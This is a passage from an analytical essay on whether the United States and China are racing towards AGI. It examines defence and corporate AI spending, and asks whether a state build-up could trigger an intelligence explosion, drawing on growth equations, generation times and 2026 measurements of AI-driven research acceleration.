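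These examples do not settle whether China is racing, because a company can profit from a claim that is also true. They do show how loosely people use the word "race". Anthropic has wanted strict limits on chip sales to China so that the United States wins, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Since people use the race to justify both selling chips to China and refusing to sell them, their talk of a race is little evidence of what China is doing.

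Some people spread the idea of a race because they thought AGI was close and dangerous, so profit was not the only motive. Transformer describes how ideas about imminent AGI and decisive advantage reached the Biden administration partly through RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes that is also Transformer's main funder.

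### How the story could come true

A false belief about a rival can produce the behaviour it describes. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call such a belief a "hyperstition". On their account, a story about the other side is enough to start a security dilemma, even without an actual weapon.

Computer chips are the nearest thing to a real example. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, partly because officials wanted to keep an American lead in AGI. China responded by speeding up its efforts to make its own chips. In testimony to a congressional committee, Chan (2026), a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, called the result a "Manhattan Project-like program" for chips. Nvidia had held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers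 had 41%. An American who saw only China's response could reasonably take it for preparation for a sprint.

However, American fears about AGI accelerated an existing Chinese programme. China had set out in 2014 to lead the world in chips by 2030, and the first Trump administration's restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei had already alarmed Beijing.

The story of a race can also weaken the people in China who would resist one. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

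Most of the sceptics' evidence dates from 2025 and early 2026. If they are right that believing in a race can create one, each American announcement makes evidence that China was not racing in 2025 a less reliable guide to whether it is racing now.

### A contest without a finish line

Other sceptics accept that the competition is real but think its supporters misunderstand what winning involves. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that national security officials are preparing for a sprint to AGI when they should prepare for a marathon of diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy. On this view, factories, hospitals and armies gain from a technology by learning to use it, which takes years and depends on skills and organisation. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) bases its case for resilience on a similar marathon, in which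 a country's success is measured by its gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China were in an "adoption competition", not an arms race, since AI made up roughly 1% of the American defence budget. He thinks that in most military revolutions, armies gained more from working out how to use a new technology than from having it first, as with tanks and aircraft. He expects warfare to become too fast for people to follow, but only over several decades.

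Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, add that a lead in AI is hard to keep. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its methods secret. Rivals still learned that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies also catch up by training their models on the answers of a competitor's model, a method known as distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

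The professors recognise that some leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades, and a single Dutch company still makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads rest on factories and skills that engineers learn by practice, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. If AI comes to depend on advantages like these, because only a few countries can supply enough chips and power, the leader's position will be more secure than o1's short lead suggests.

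Arbel and Tokson also argue that, since the race has no finish line, a state could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring it for ever, or threatening it into submission. Aschenbrenner's plan includes something close to the last of these. Arbel and Tokson want politicians who talk of winning to defend that kind of victory openly, because few voters would recognise it as winning a race.

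The main difficulty for this view is that an intelligence explosion might greatly enlarge a short lead, and the slow work of adoption would then matter less. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and that progress would run into shortages of hardware and electricity long before a lead became permanent. They concede that the argument changes if self-improvement compounds without slowing. AI competition therefore resembles a marathon as long as people and factories limit the speed of progress, but those who fear a race expect that to change.

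### What Washington has done

The American government has talked about an AI race more consistently than it has pursued one. In 2024, when the US-China commission recommended a crash programme to acquire AGI, the Biden administration was mainly trying to slow China down through export controls. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, which promised that the United States would win as it had won the race to the Moon.

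Transformer summarises the plan's contents as removing regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and other infrastructure, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for government, above all for defence. Its declared goal was to have the largest AI "ecosystem", so that other countries would adopt American standards. Several of the officials responsible did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Rendall and colleagues see a similar inconsistency in the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would rule the world would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it get there first.

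The Genesis Mission is closer to a state programme of AI research. Trump ordered it in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up work in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Its aim is scientific discovery, not AGI, and an executive order cannot provide new money. But the government could later use a platform on which AI does research, including on chips, for a more ambitious purpose.

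The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has used stronger language. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo ordering the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as writing that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what its operators intend. The memo concerns existing kinds of AI in military use, but in it Hegseth accepted the trade-off that critics of racing most fear.

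In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's work on drones and other machines that act without constant human control. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the twelfth combatant command, the type of headquarters that directs American forces in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. Vincent (2026) described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* an internal memo of 30 November that set deadlines for getting it started. Officials want to have a commander ready for the president to nominate by early January and the command in operation by October 2027. Defense Daily reported in *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* that they also need legislation from Congress, where support is in doubt.

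None of these measures is the single programme to acquire AGI that the commission proposed, but such a programme could still exist or be coming. A classified project would not appear in the public documents, though its data centres would be hard to hide. In autumn 2026, the military commentary website RealClearDefense introduced an article by saying that federal policy on "Super Intelligence" was "moving rapidly toward implementation".

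### What Beijing has done

The sceptics' best evidence comes from China's official plans. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it meant to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American worries about losing a race date from that plan. But China's main current plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It promotes the use of AI in industry and public services, and its most urgent priorities are economic growth and an ageing population. The country's chief economic planning body has compared AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet, none of which gave the country that first developed it control of the world.

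The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind. Still, the earlier blueprint did not mention AGI, so its inclusion in the new plan could be cited as evidence of a sprint.

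Experts inside China give a similar picture. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and see today's methods as a promising but probably insufficient route to it. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a meeting in Tokyo where a Chinese expert acknowledged some interest in AGI but said that it drove neither Party policy nor the investment decisions of entrepreneurs and local governments. Chinese officials have also shown interest in cooperating on safety. In February 2025 government-backed experts launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries, and in July Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan for the global governance of AI. These steps commit a government to little, and it could take them while racing, so they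 are weaker evidence than its decisions about money and machines.

The Chinese government has made no concerted move to gather the country's scarce chips in a few places, as it would need to do to build AGI by the methods of the leading American companies. On spending and hardware, this is the strongest evidence that the race is exaggerated. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download. A government in a secret race would probably have stopped them, as the United States stopped physicists from publishing on nuclear fission during the Second World War.

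Some evidence counts against the view that the race is exaggerated. The founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment and a Reuters report that Beijing told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice is the kind of step governments take to protect secrets. China's Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American restrictions on technology, especially chips.

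The Chinese state also backs laboratories whose declared purpose is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical that ever-larger language models will produce it. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Few American companies have bet on this approach, and it may fail. But if it worked, counting China's giant data centres would have been a poor way for foreigners to judge its intentions.

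Military AI is the least visible part of the race. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence, but China does not publish what it spends on this. When Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, his company was winning Pentagon contracts.

A more basic uncertainty is whether China is holding back by choice. Its laboratories have far fewer advanced chips and less capital than their American competitors. As Chan put it, if everything came down to computing power and AGI, the United States would hold the decisive advantage. A government in that position might sensibly concentrate on cheap models, wide adoption and robots, whatever it thought of superintelligence. Huawei and China's largest chipmakers hope to increase output of advanced chips fivefold within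 a year or two. If they succeed and the chips spread among companies and cloud services, the sceptics' reading will look much stronger. If Beijing instead directs the chips to one laboratory, it will seem that China had been holding back because it lacked the means to compete.

### Public money and private money

For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $1,450 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows $350 billion of this outside the normal annual budget, including $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The steepest rise was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other autonomous weapons and replaced the Replicator drone programme. According to Trimble, in *Debrief*, the group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion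 for it, about 240 times as much.

Little of this is a race for superintelligence. DefenseScoop (2026) put the total request for drones and defences against them at $70 billion, and officials said all of it would go into existing systems and technologies. AI and data infrastructure were a separate presidential priority, alongside missile defence and the arms industry. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that most of the drone money would also have to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures with a simple majority. By December 2026, Defense Daily was reporting that this route appeared to have hit a dead end.

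| What the money is for | Amount | Period | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request for AI | $1.8 billion | 2024 | Past request | Transformer |
| Autonomous Warfare Group at launch | $225 million | Late 2025 | Starting budget | Trimble |
| Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Requested, mostly through reconciliation | Trimble |
| Next-generation technology and autonomy | $102.5 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | Department of War |
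| Alibaba's investment in AI | Over $53 billion | Three years | Company plan | Chan |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | 2026 | Company plans as of April | Chan |

The two requests for fiscal 2027 probably overlap, so they should not be added together. The four American companies planned to spend more than six times the larger of the two in a single year, or about 45% of the whole defence request. Scharre's 1% of a budget then near $900 billion is roughly $9 billion, and the companies planned to spend about seventy times that.

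His figure would rise to about 7% if Congress approved the $102.5 billion and the Pentagon counted all of it as AI. But much of that money would buy airframes, motors and explosives. Congress had not approved it, and early in December the White House was asking for exceptions in the next stopgap funding bill to protect its plans for munitions and missile defence.

The comparison also makes a Chinese sprint look unlikely for now. Alibaba's plan is about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies average about $160 billion each. Beijing has created a $138 billion national venture fund, and robots and other AI with a physical body are a key target, but the fund also covers other technologies. Lower costs and greater efficiency in China explain some of the gap, but no plausible saving would close a ninefold difference. Even so, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the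 American ones by copying, smuggling chips and making real advances of their own.

Private spending also has purposes other than a race to superintelligence. The four companies rent out computing power, run search engines and sell advertising, and much of the capacity they are building will be used to answer customers' questions. But the same chips can train new models or carry out AI research, so whoever controls the companies' data centres also controls most of the capacity that a state programme would need.

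### What a defence build-up would add

The money from a defence build-up would, on its own, add little to spending on this scale. If the Pentagon spent a tenth of its $1,450 billion request on AI data centres, that would be $145 billion, or about 22% on top of the four companies' plans. The real increase would be smaller, because the government would be competing with the companies for the same chips, transformers and electricians, and some of the money would go towards higher prices.

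A government can do more about the shortages themselves. The mandatory part of the 2027 request includes $113 billion for the industrial base, more than for any other purpose. Of this, $48.7 billion would go to critical minerals, which the Pentagon wants partly for batteries and microelectronics. Another $23.6 billion would pay for loans and purchase commitments under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries it considers vital, including chip packaging. A further $20 billion would support up to $200 billion in loans to companies and projects. Much of this money would go first to munitions and missiles, and new mines and factories take years to open, so the spending would do more to sustain an AI boom at the end of the decade than to speed one up next year.

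A government's authority could matter more than its money. If the four companies had equal numbers of chips, a government that took half of the total for one project would give that project twice as many as any single company had before, without buying anything. This would concentrate computing power in a way that China has not achieved and that competition between American companies prevents. But the companies would lose customers whose payments help to fund the next round of data centres. That might not matter for a short emergency programme, but a build-up lasting several years would weaken the boom it relied on.

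A state might matter most if the boom faltered. The companies are investing in expectation of future sales, and investors could lose patience before AI research becomes largely automatic. Private spending would then drop sharply. A government convinced that its security depended on superintelligence could go on paying when shareholders would not, just as governments have kept shipyards and aircraft factories open between wars. The build-up would then be replacing the boom rather than adding to it, and the $650 billion of private money would no longer be a reason to treat the state as a minor player.

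The largest difference may be in robotics. American companies have put most of their money into software and data centres, and Chan thinks they may struggle to mass-produce robots the way Chinese manufacturers can, because those manufacturers have suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric motors nearby. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are trying out humanoid robots on assembly lines. Large military orders for drones and other autonomous machines would give American factories a reason to build the same kind of supply chain. An industrial explosion would need these industries first, so the long contest to adopt AI that sceptics describe could put China in a strong position for such an explosion, even if nobody in Beijing is trying to build superintelligence.

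## Could a build-up set off an intelligence explosion?

Large military orders could help a country build the chip and robot industries that very fast growth would need. But they could set off runaway progress only if better AI speeds up AI development enough to keep the process going, and if money or state power can shorten the steps that hold it back.

### Four feedback loops

AI can speed up its own progress by writing better software for training and running AI, designing better chips, and helping to build and run more chip factories. It can also control robots that build more robots, along with the mines and power stations that everything else depends on. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill classified intelligence explosions by the feedback loops that drive them. An explosion might involve software alone, software and chip design, or those two plus the mass production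 of chips.

These loops run at very different speeds. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an AI agent can take seconds to redesign the program that organises its own work. Finding a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

A government could affect the software loop within months by taking chips and the best models from several companies and giving them to one project. But it could add less there than to the chip and robot loops, because companies already spend far more on AI than defence ministries do. Guaranteed government orders can persuade firms to build chip and robot factories they would not otherwise risk building, though those factories take years to open.

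The software loop might be enough on its own. In a 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, Daniel Eth and Davidson found that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers had to grow to sustain that improvement. On their model, the first AI that could do all of the research might create far more advanced systems within months, even without any additional chips. Such an explosion would not need a government programme, since companies would produce one as soon as their AI could do all of the research.

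### The growth equation

Economists often describe such a loop with one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is how good AI is at improving AI, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace and covers everything that stays the same as AI improves, such as a fixed stock of chips. The exponent r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement.

The threshold for an explosion without limit is r = 1. At that value, A grows exponentially and always takes the same time to double. Below it, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Above it, each doubling takes less time and A becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the strict sense.

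Suppose that A first doubles in 12 months. If r = 2, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite at month 24. If r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. Doubling k halves all of these doubling times. With r = 2, A then becomes infinite at month 12. With r = 1, A doubles every 6 months but is still finite on every date. A one-off increase in chips or money that raises only k can therefore bring an explosion forward, but it cannot cause one that would otherwise never happen.

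A build-up could cause an intelligence explosion only by raising the exponent r. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much progress rises with research effort, and it falls when researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. So r exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, illustrate this with central estimates from earlier research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give r = 1.39. If software quality initially doubled about every 4.5 months, the equation would reach infinity in about 17 months. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are not forecasts. Small errors in λ and β can change which side of the threshold the process falls on.

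The estimates also leave out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which a government might supply. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If AI multiplies the labour while the supply of chips stays fixed, only half of λ counts, and the same estimates give r of about 0.7. Progress would still be rapid at first, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

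This calculation combines two rough sets of assumptions, and clever AI researchers might learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. But it shows how a build-up could do more than raise k. If better AI also led to more chips, the missing half of λ would count again and r could rise above 1. A government that used better AI to expand chip production might then set off an explosion that software alone would not have produced.

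Progress can also continue below the threshold if someone keeps adding chips and researchers from outside the loop, as companies have done for years. Growth that a state funded this way would last only as long as the extra spending did.

### Why generation time matters

The equation treats progress as continuous, but a laboratory improves AI in rounds that each take time. Ord therefore counts rounds and considers how long each one lasts. He proves that AI's ability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time and their combined gains grow without limit.

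Improvements can add up to infinity in a finite time only if generation time, the length of each round of improvement, shrinks towards zero. If every round took at least a day, a year would contain at most 366 rounds, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If generations last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time, infinitely many fit within 24 months. If the nth generation instead lasts 12 months divided by n, giving 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, generation time still shrinks towards zero, but the total eventually exceeds any length of time.

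If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build, ability stays finite on every date, however large the gain per generation. Suppose every generation takes exactly 12 months and squares the ability of the last, starting from 2. Ability is 4 after one year, then 16, 256 and 65,536. This growth overtakes any exponential but never reaches infinity. Such growth is rare in the smooth equation, but Ord shows that it becomes the normal case once generations take time. In Li and colleagues' model, a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it also rules out infinite ability.

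Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He sketches an explosion in which progress begins at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, until generation time reaches its minimum. Progress then continues at a steady but very fast exponential rate before levelling off at some limit of hardware, data or intelligence itself.

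Ord knows of nobody in the field who expects real ability to become infinite, so his theorem is about how the fast period ends. It gives little reassurance about safety. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a laboratory would make a decade of progress every year. For a government, how short a generation can get matters more than whether a model contains a singularity.

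### What doubling the budget would change

The table applies this to a build-up. It assumes, generously, that doubling the budget halves every generation time except where a minimum applies.

| Generation times | Generations finished by month 36 | With the budget doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months every time | 3 | 6 |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, with no minimum | Infinitely many, by month 24 | Infinitely many, by month 12 |
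| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months, then 1 month every time | 17 | 28, if the minimum is still 1 month |

The last row is the most realistic of the three. The richer project reaches the same top speed about a year earlier, and from then on it stays 11 months ahead of where it would have been. Further money would help only if it shortened the minimum.

Real budgets would buy less than the table suggests. Suppose half of a 12-month generation is training and testing that nobody can speed up. Doubling the budget cuts the generation to 9 months at best, so in three years the project finishes four generations instead of three. On Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the computing power for experiments while labour stays the same speeds up the search for better methods by a factor of about 1.4, so a 12-month round of research would take about eight and a half months.

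### What researchers measured in 2026

By late 2026, AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal records, data on unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

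METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. It roughly estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). So far AI has mainly assisted human researchers, though METR saw some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these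 answers very weak evidence.

Cotra, who did not work on the study, argues that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' output. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the methods used. Only progress in methods sped up, so she reasons that methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Labour is half of what produces better methods, so she squares that figure and concludes that labour rose four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. If she is right, a government could not get the same effect by hiring more researchers.

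Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain makes the next one come faster, points to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of the pace does not show that another will follow, because it could come from a process with r above 1 or from a useful assistant whose benefits are about to level off. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot settle the question. If an index grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern for ever would not produce a singularity.

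The most recent tests suggest that AI progress depends heavily on the kind of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure models by the longest task they complete half the time, where a task's length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially after METR added much longer tasks. Models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Deciding what to study next is a large part of research, so weak judgement could leave people as the slowest step in AI development.

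OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings from inside another laboratory. Between March and October, the company's agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the work of launching them and 25% of the work of writing the code that runs finished models.

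Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that popular forecasts are far too fast. It finds that, at an 80% success rate, the real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle in October were much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is good evidence against treating a model's score on METR's tests as the length of real research it can do alone. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

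A new training method might also explain some of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Developers train these models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, so the gains may not extend to other work. But METR's comparison period includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival alone does not explain why progress doubled again after October 2025.

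The measurements therefore support a real acceleration that began without any national programme, but they do not show that it will become self-reinforcing. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an observer looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with models that Anthropic had not released. A rival government that judged progress by the products on sale would therefore learn of the acceleration late.

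### Bottlenecks and emergency powers

A government in an emergency can spend without expecting a profit, override planning rules, have its orders filled first and make companies work together. These powers would relieve some shortages much more than others.

| Bottleneck | What a government could do | What it could not quickly change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Pool companies' chips, claim new ones first, pay for factories | The years needed to build factories and the machines that equip them |
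| Electricity | Speed up permits and grid connections, divert power from other users | Shortages of turbines and transformers |
| Experiments | Provide chips to run more of them at once | The time each takes, when the next depends on its result |
| Researchers | Bring teams together, issue visas, raise pay | The small number of people with the right experience |

Pooling existing chips would be the quickest way for a government to give one project more computing power. Suppose the leading laboratory's computing power grows fourfold every year, and a government doubles it by merging that laboratory with a rival of the same size. The merged project would have the computing power the laboratory had expected to have six months later. That is a useful gain, but the government can make it only once. Unless the total supply of chips also grew faster, the project's computing power would then grow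 at the old rate from a higher starting point. The merger would also slow the work while people with different tools and habits learned to work together.

Emergency powers are best suited to easing a shortage of electricity. Companies wait for permits, grid connections and the agreement of neighbours, and a government can shorten all of these waits. It can also take power from other users, though voters and other industries would notice. Extra electricity speeds up research only where chips would otherwise sit idle.

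Chip factories are harder to build quickly. A plant ordered in 2027 would be unlikely to produce many chips before 2030. Its output would also depend on a few specialised suppliers, some of them abroad, that would need to expand their own factories. A crash programme could equip several plants at once and accept waste, but the supply of chipmaking machines would still limit it.

The shortage of researchers may matter less than it once did, because AI is beginning to do their work. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Their willingness to give up a larger share of staff suggests that computing power is the scarcer of the two. A build-up that concentrated on recruiting scientists, as wartime weapons programmes did, would therefore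 be addressing the less serious shortage.

Experiments that take a fixed time are the hardest limit. Ten thousand extra chips let a laboratory test a hundred ideas at once, but they don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Physical work also causes delays, such as making a new chip to find out whether its design works. These delays set the minimum generation time, and so limit how fast an explosion could run. Extra money alone would do little to shorten them, but AI may do so by predicting results well enough to make some experiments unnecessary.

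METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. If the finding is right, a build-up would have few bottlenecks to relieve in its first year, since the leading companies would already have most of what they needed. Emergency powers would matter more later, if the companies ran short of chips, electricity or investors.

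### Factories that build factories

An industrial explosion would remove the limits caused by physical shortages, because robots could build more chip plants, power stations and robots. It would also be the surest way for a build-up to change the course of AI, though a slow one.

*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over physical work, and eventually machines build things at the scale of molecules. Davidson and Hadshar think the amount of physical labour could double in days in the last stage, though that stage is much more speculative than the others.

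The opening stage needs few robots, so a government could start it soon after AI became good enough. *The industrial explosion* estimates that better guidance could double what each worker produces and that better-run firms could treble output again. Moving people from offices into manual work could double the number of manual workers. Together these gains would raise output about tenfold. The estimate is uncertain, and a worker with excellent instructions still needs a machine and materials. But wartime governments already know how to direct firms and move workers between industries, so a defence programme might do better than the market at this stage.

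In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Ten such years would multiply output about a thousandfold. A build-up cannot begin at this rate, because the robots have to be made first.

Robot makers are far from that point. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, production doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are not in short supply. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Reducer supply limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. At the average growth rate, reaching that limit would take about 15 years, though growth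 varies widely between types of robot.

A government could shorten this delay by ordering reducers, and the plants that make them, before customers exist. But the military robots that governments most want are drones, and most drones have no joints that need reducers. Large drone orders would expand the supply of motors, batteries and sensors but do little for the supply of reducers, the scarcest part. A government trying to win a war would therefore buy different machines from one trying to start an industrial explosion.

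If the robots did arrive, a larger stock of chips would no longer be a one-off addition by the state, because better AI would produce the chips that led to still better AI. That would raise r as well as k in the growth equation. Even so, each round of this loop would include the time it takes to build and equip a factory. By Ord's theorem, the process could not reach infinity in finite time unless robots could build factories ever faster without limit, and no known technology could do that.

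### Trigger, bring forward or make little difference

If an intelligence explosion is possible, a build-up that began in 2027 would most probably make it happen sooner. Companies are already spending heavily, and AI was speeding up Anthropic's research before any government had a national programme to build superintelligence. If the software loop can sustain itself, companies will set off the explosion, and a government that pooled their chips might hasten it by some months, perhaps a year. The government might also delay it by disrupting the laboratories or moving their staff to weapons work.

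A build-up could set off an intelligence explosion if software progress slowed because experiments needed chips that the market no longer provided. State-funded factories might then complete the feedback loop through chips and robots and push r above 1. That would take most of a decade, and companies might eventually have built the same factories anyway. If the slowest step is an experiment or test that nobody can hurry, a build-up would do little to speed up progress, however much governments spent.

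Observers could begin to tell these cases apart before any build-up started, most usefully by tracking generation time. Ord suggests that governments require the leading laboratories to report how long each round of training takes, which would not need a secret programme. If generations were shortening at companies that receive no state help, that would mean an explosion was already developing, and a later build-up could at most hasten it. If generations stopped shortening at a few months, that would suggest a fixed minimum. If progress slowed soon after companies cut back on chips, then recovered as state-funded factories opened, there would be good reason to think the build-up was the cause.

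The effect of chips on progress can also be tested now. Laboratories sometimes receive a large batch of new chips while their staff and methods stay much the same. If their research then speeds up noticeably, extra computing power from a government would probably speed it up too. If it doesn't, a national project that collected chips would achieve less than hoped. Public benchmarks are too slow for this test because they measure finished models, so it would need evaluators inside the laboratories, like those METR had at Anthropic.

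Even with such access, the signs could come late. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer must see to distinguish a steady pace of discovery from an accelerating one. In their illustrative example, improvements are 10% each and the explosion is on average 17 months away. By their formula, an observer who accepts a 5% risk of error would need to see about 29 improvements, which would take roughly 11 months, or two-thirds of the time. Larger improvements would arrive less often, so the observer would have to wait longer.

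In the same model, the date also does not become clearer, in percentage terms, as it approaches. Even an observer who knows every parameter is as uncertain about the time left with a month to go as with a year to go. Real observers do not know the parameters, and a foreign government would see only the models that companies chose to release. Officials who waited for proof of an explosion before starting a build-up would probably start after the time when it could have had the most effect.

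## Does rivalry make states take greater risks?

A government that starts a build-up before it has proof of an explosion must also decide how careful its laboratories should be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own AI if they believe others are taking fewer precautions. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this belief would lead a sensible government to take less care. The answers vary because modellers assume different things about what governments want, how many are competing and what each knows about the others.

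### Giving up safety for speed

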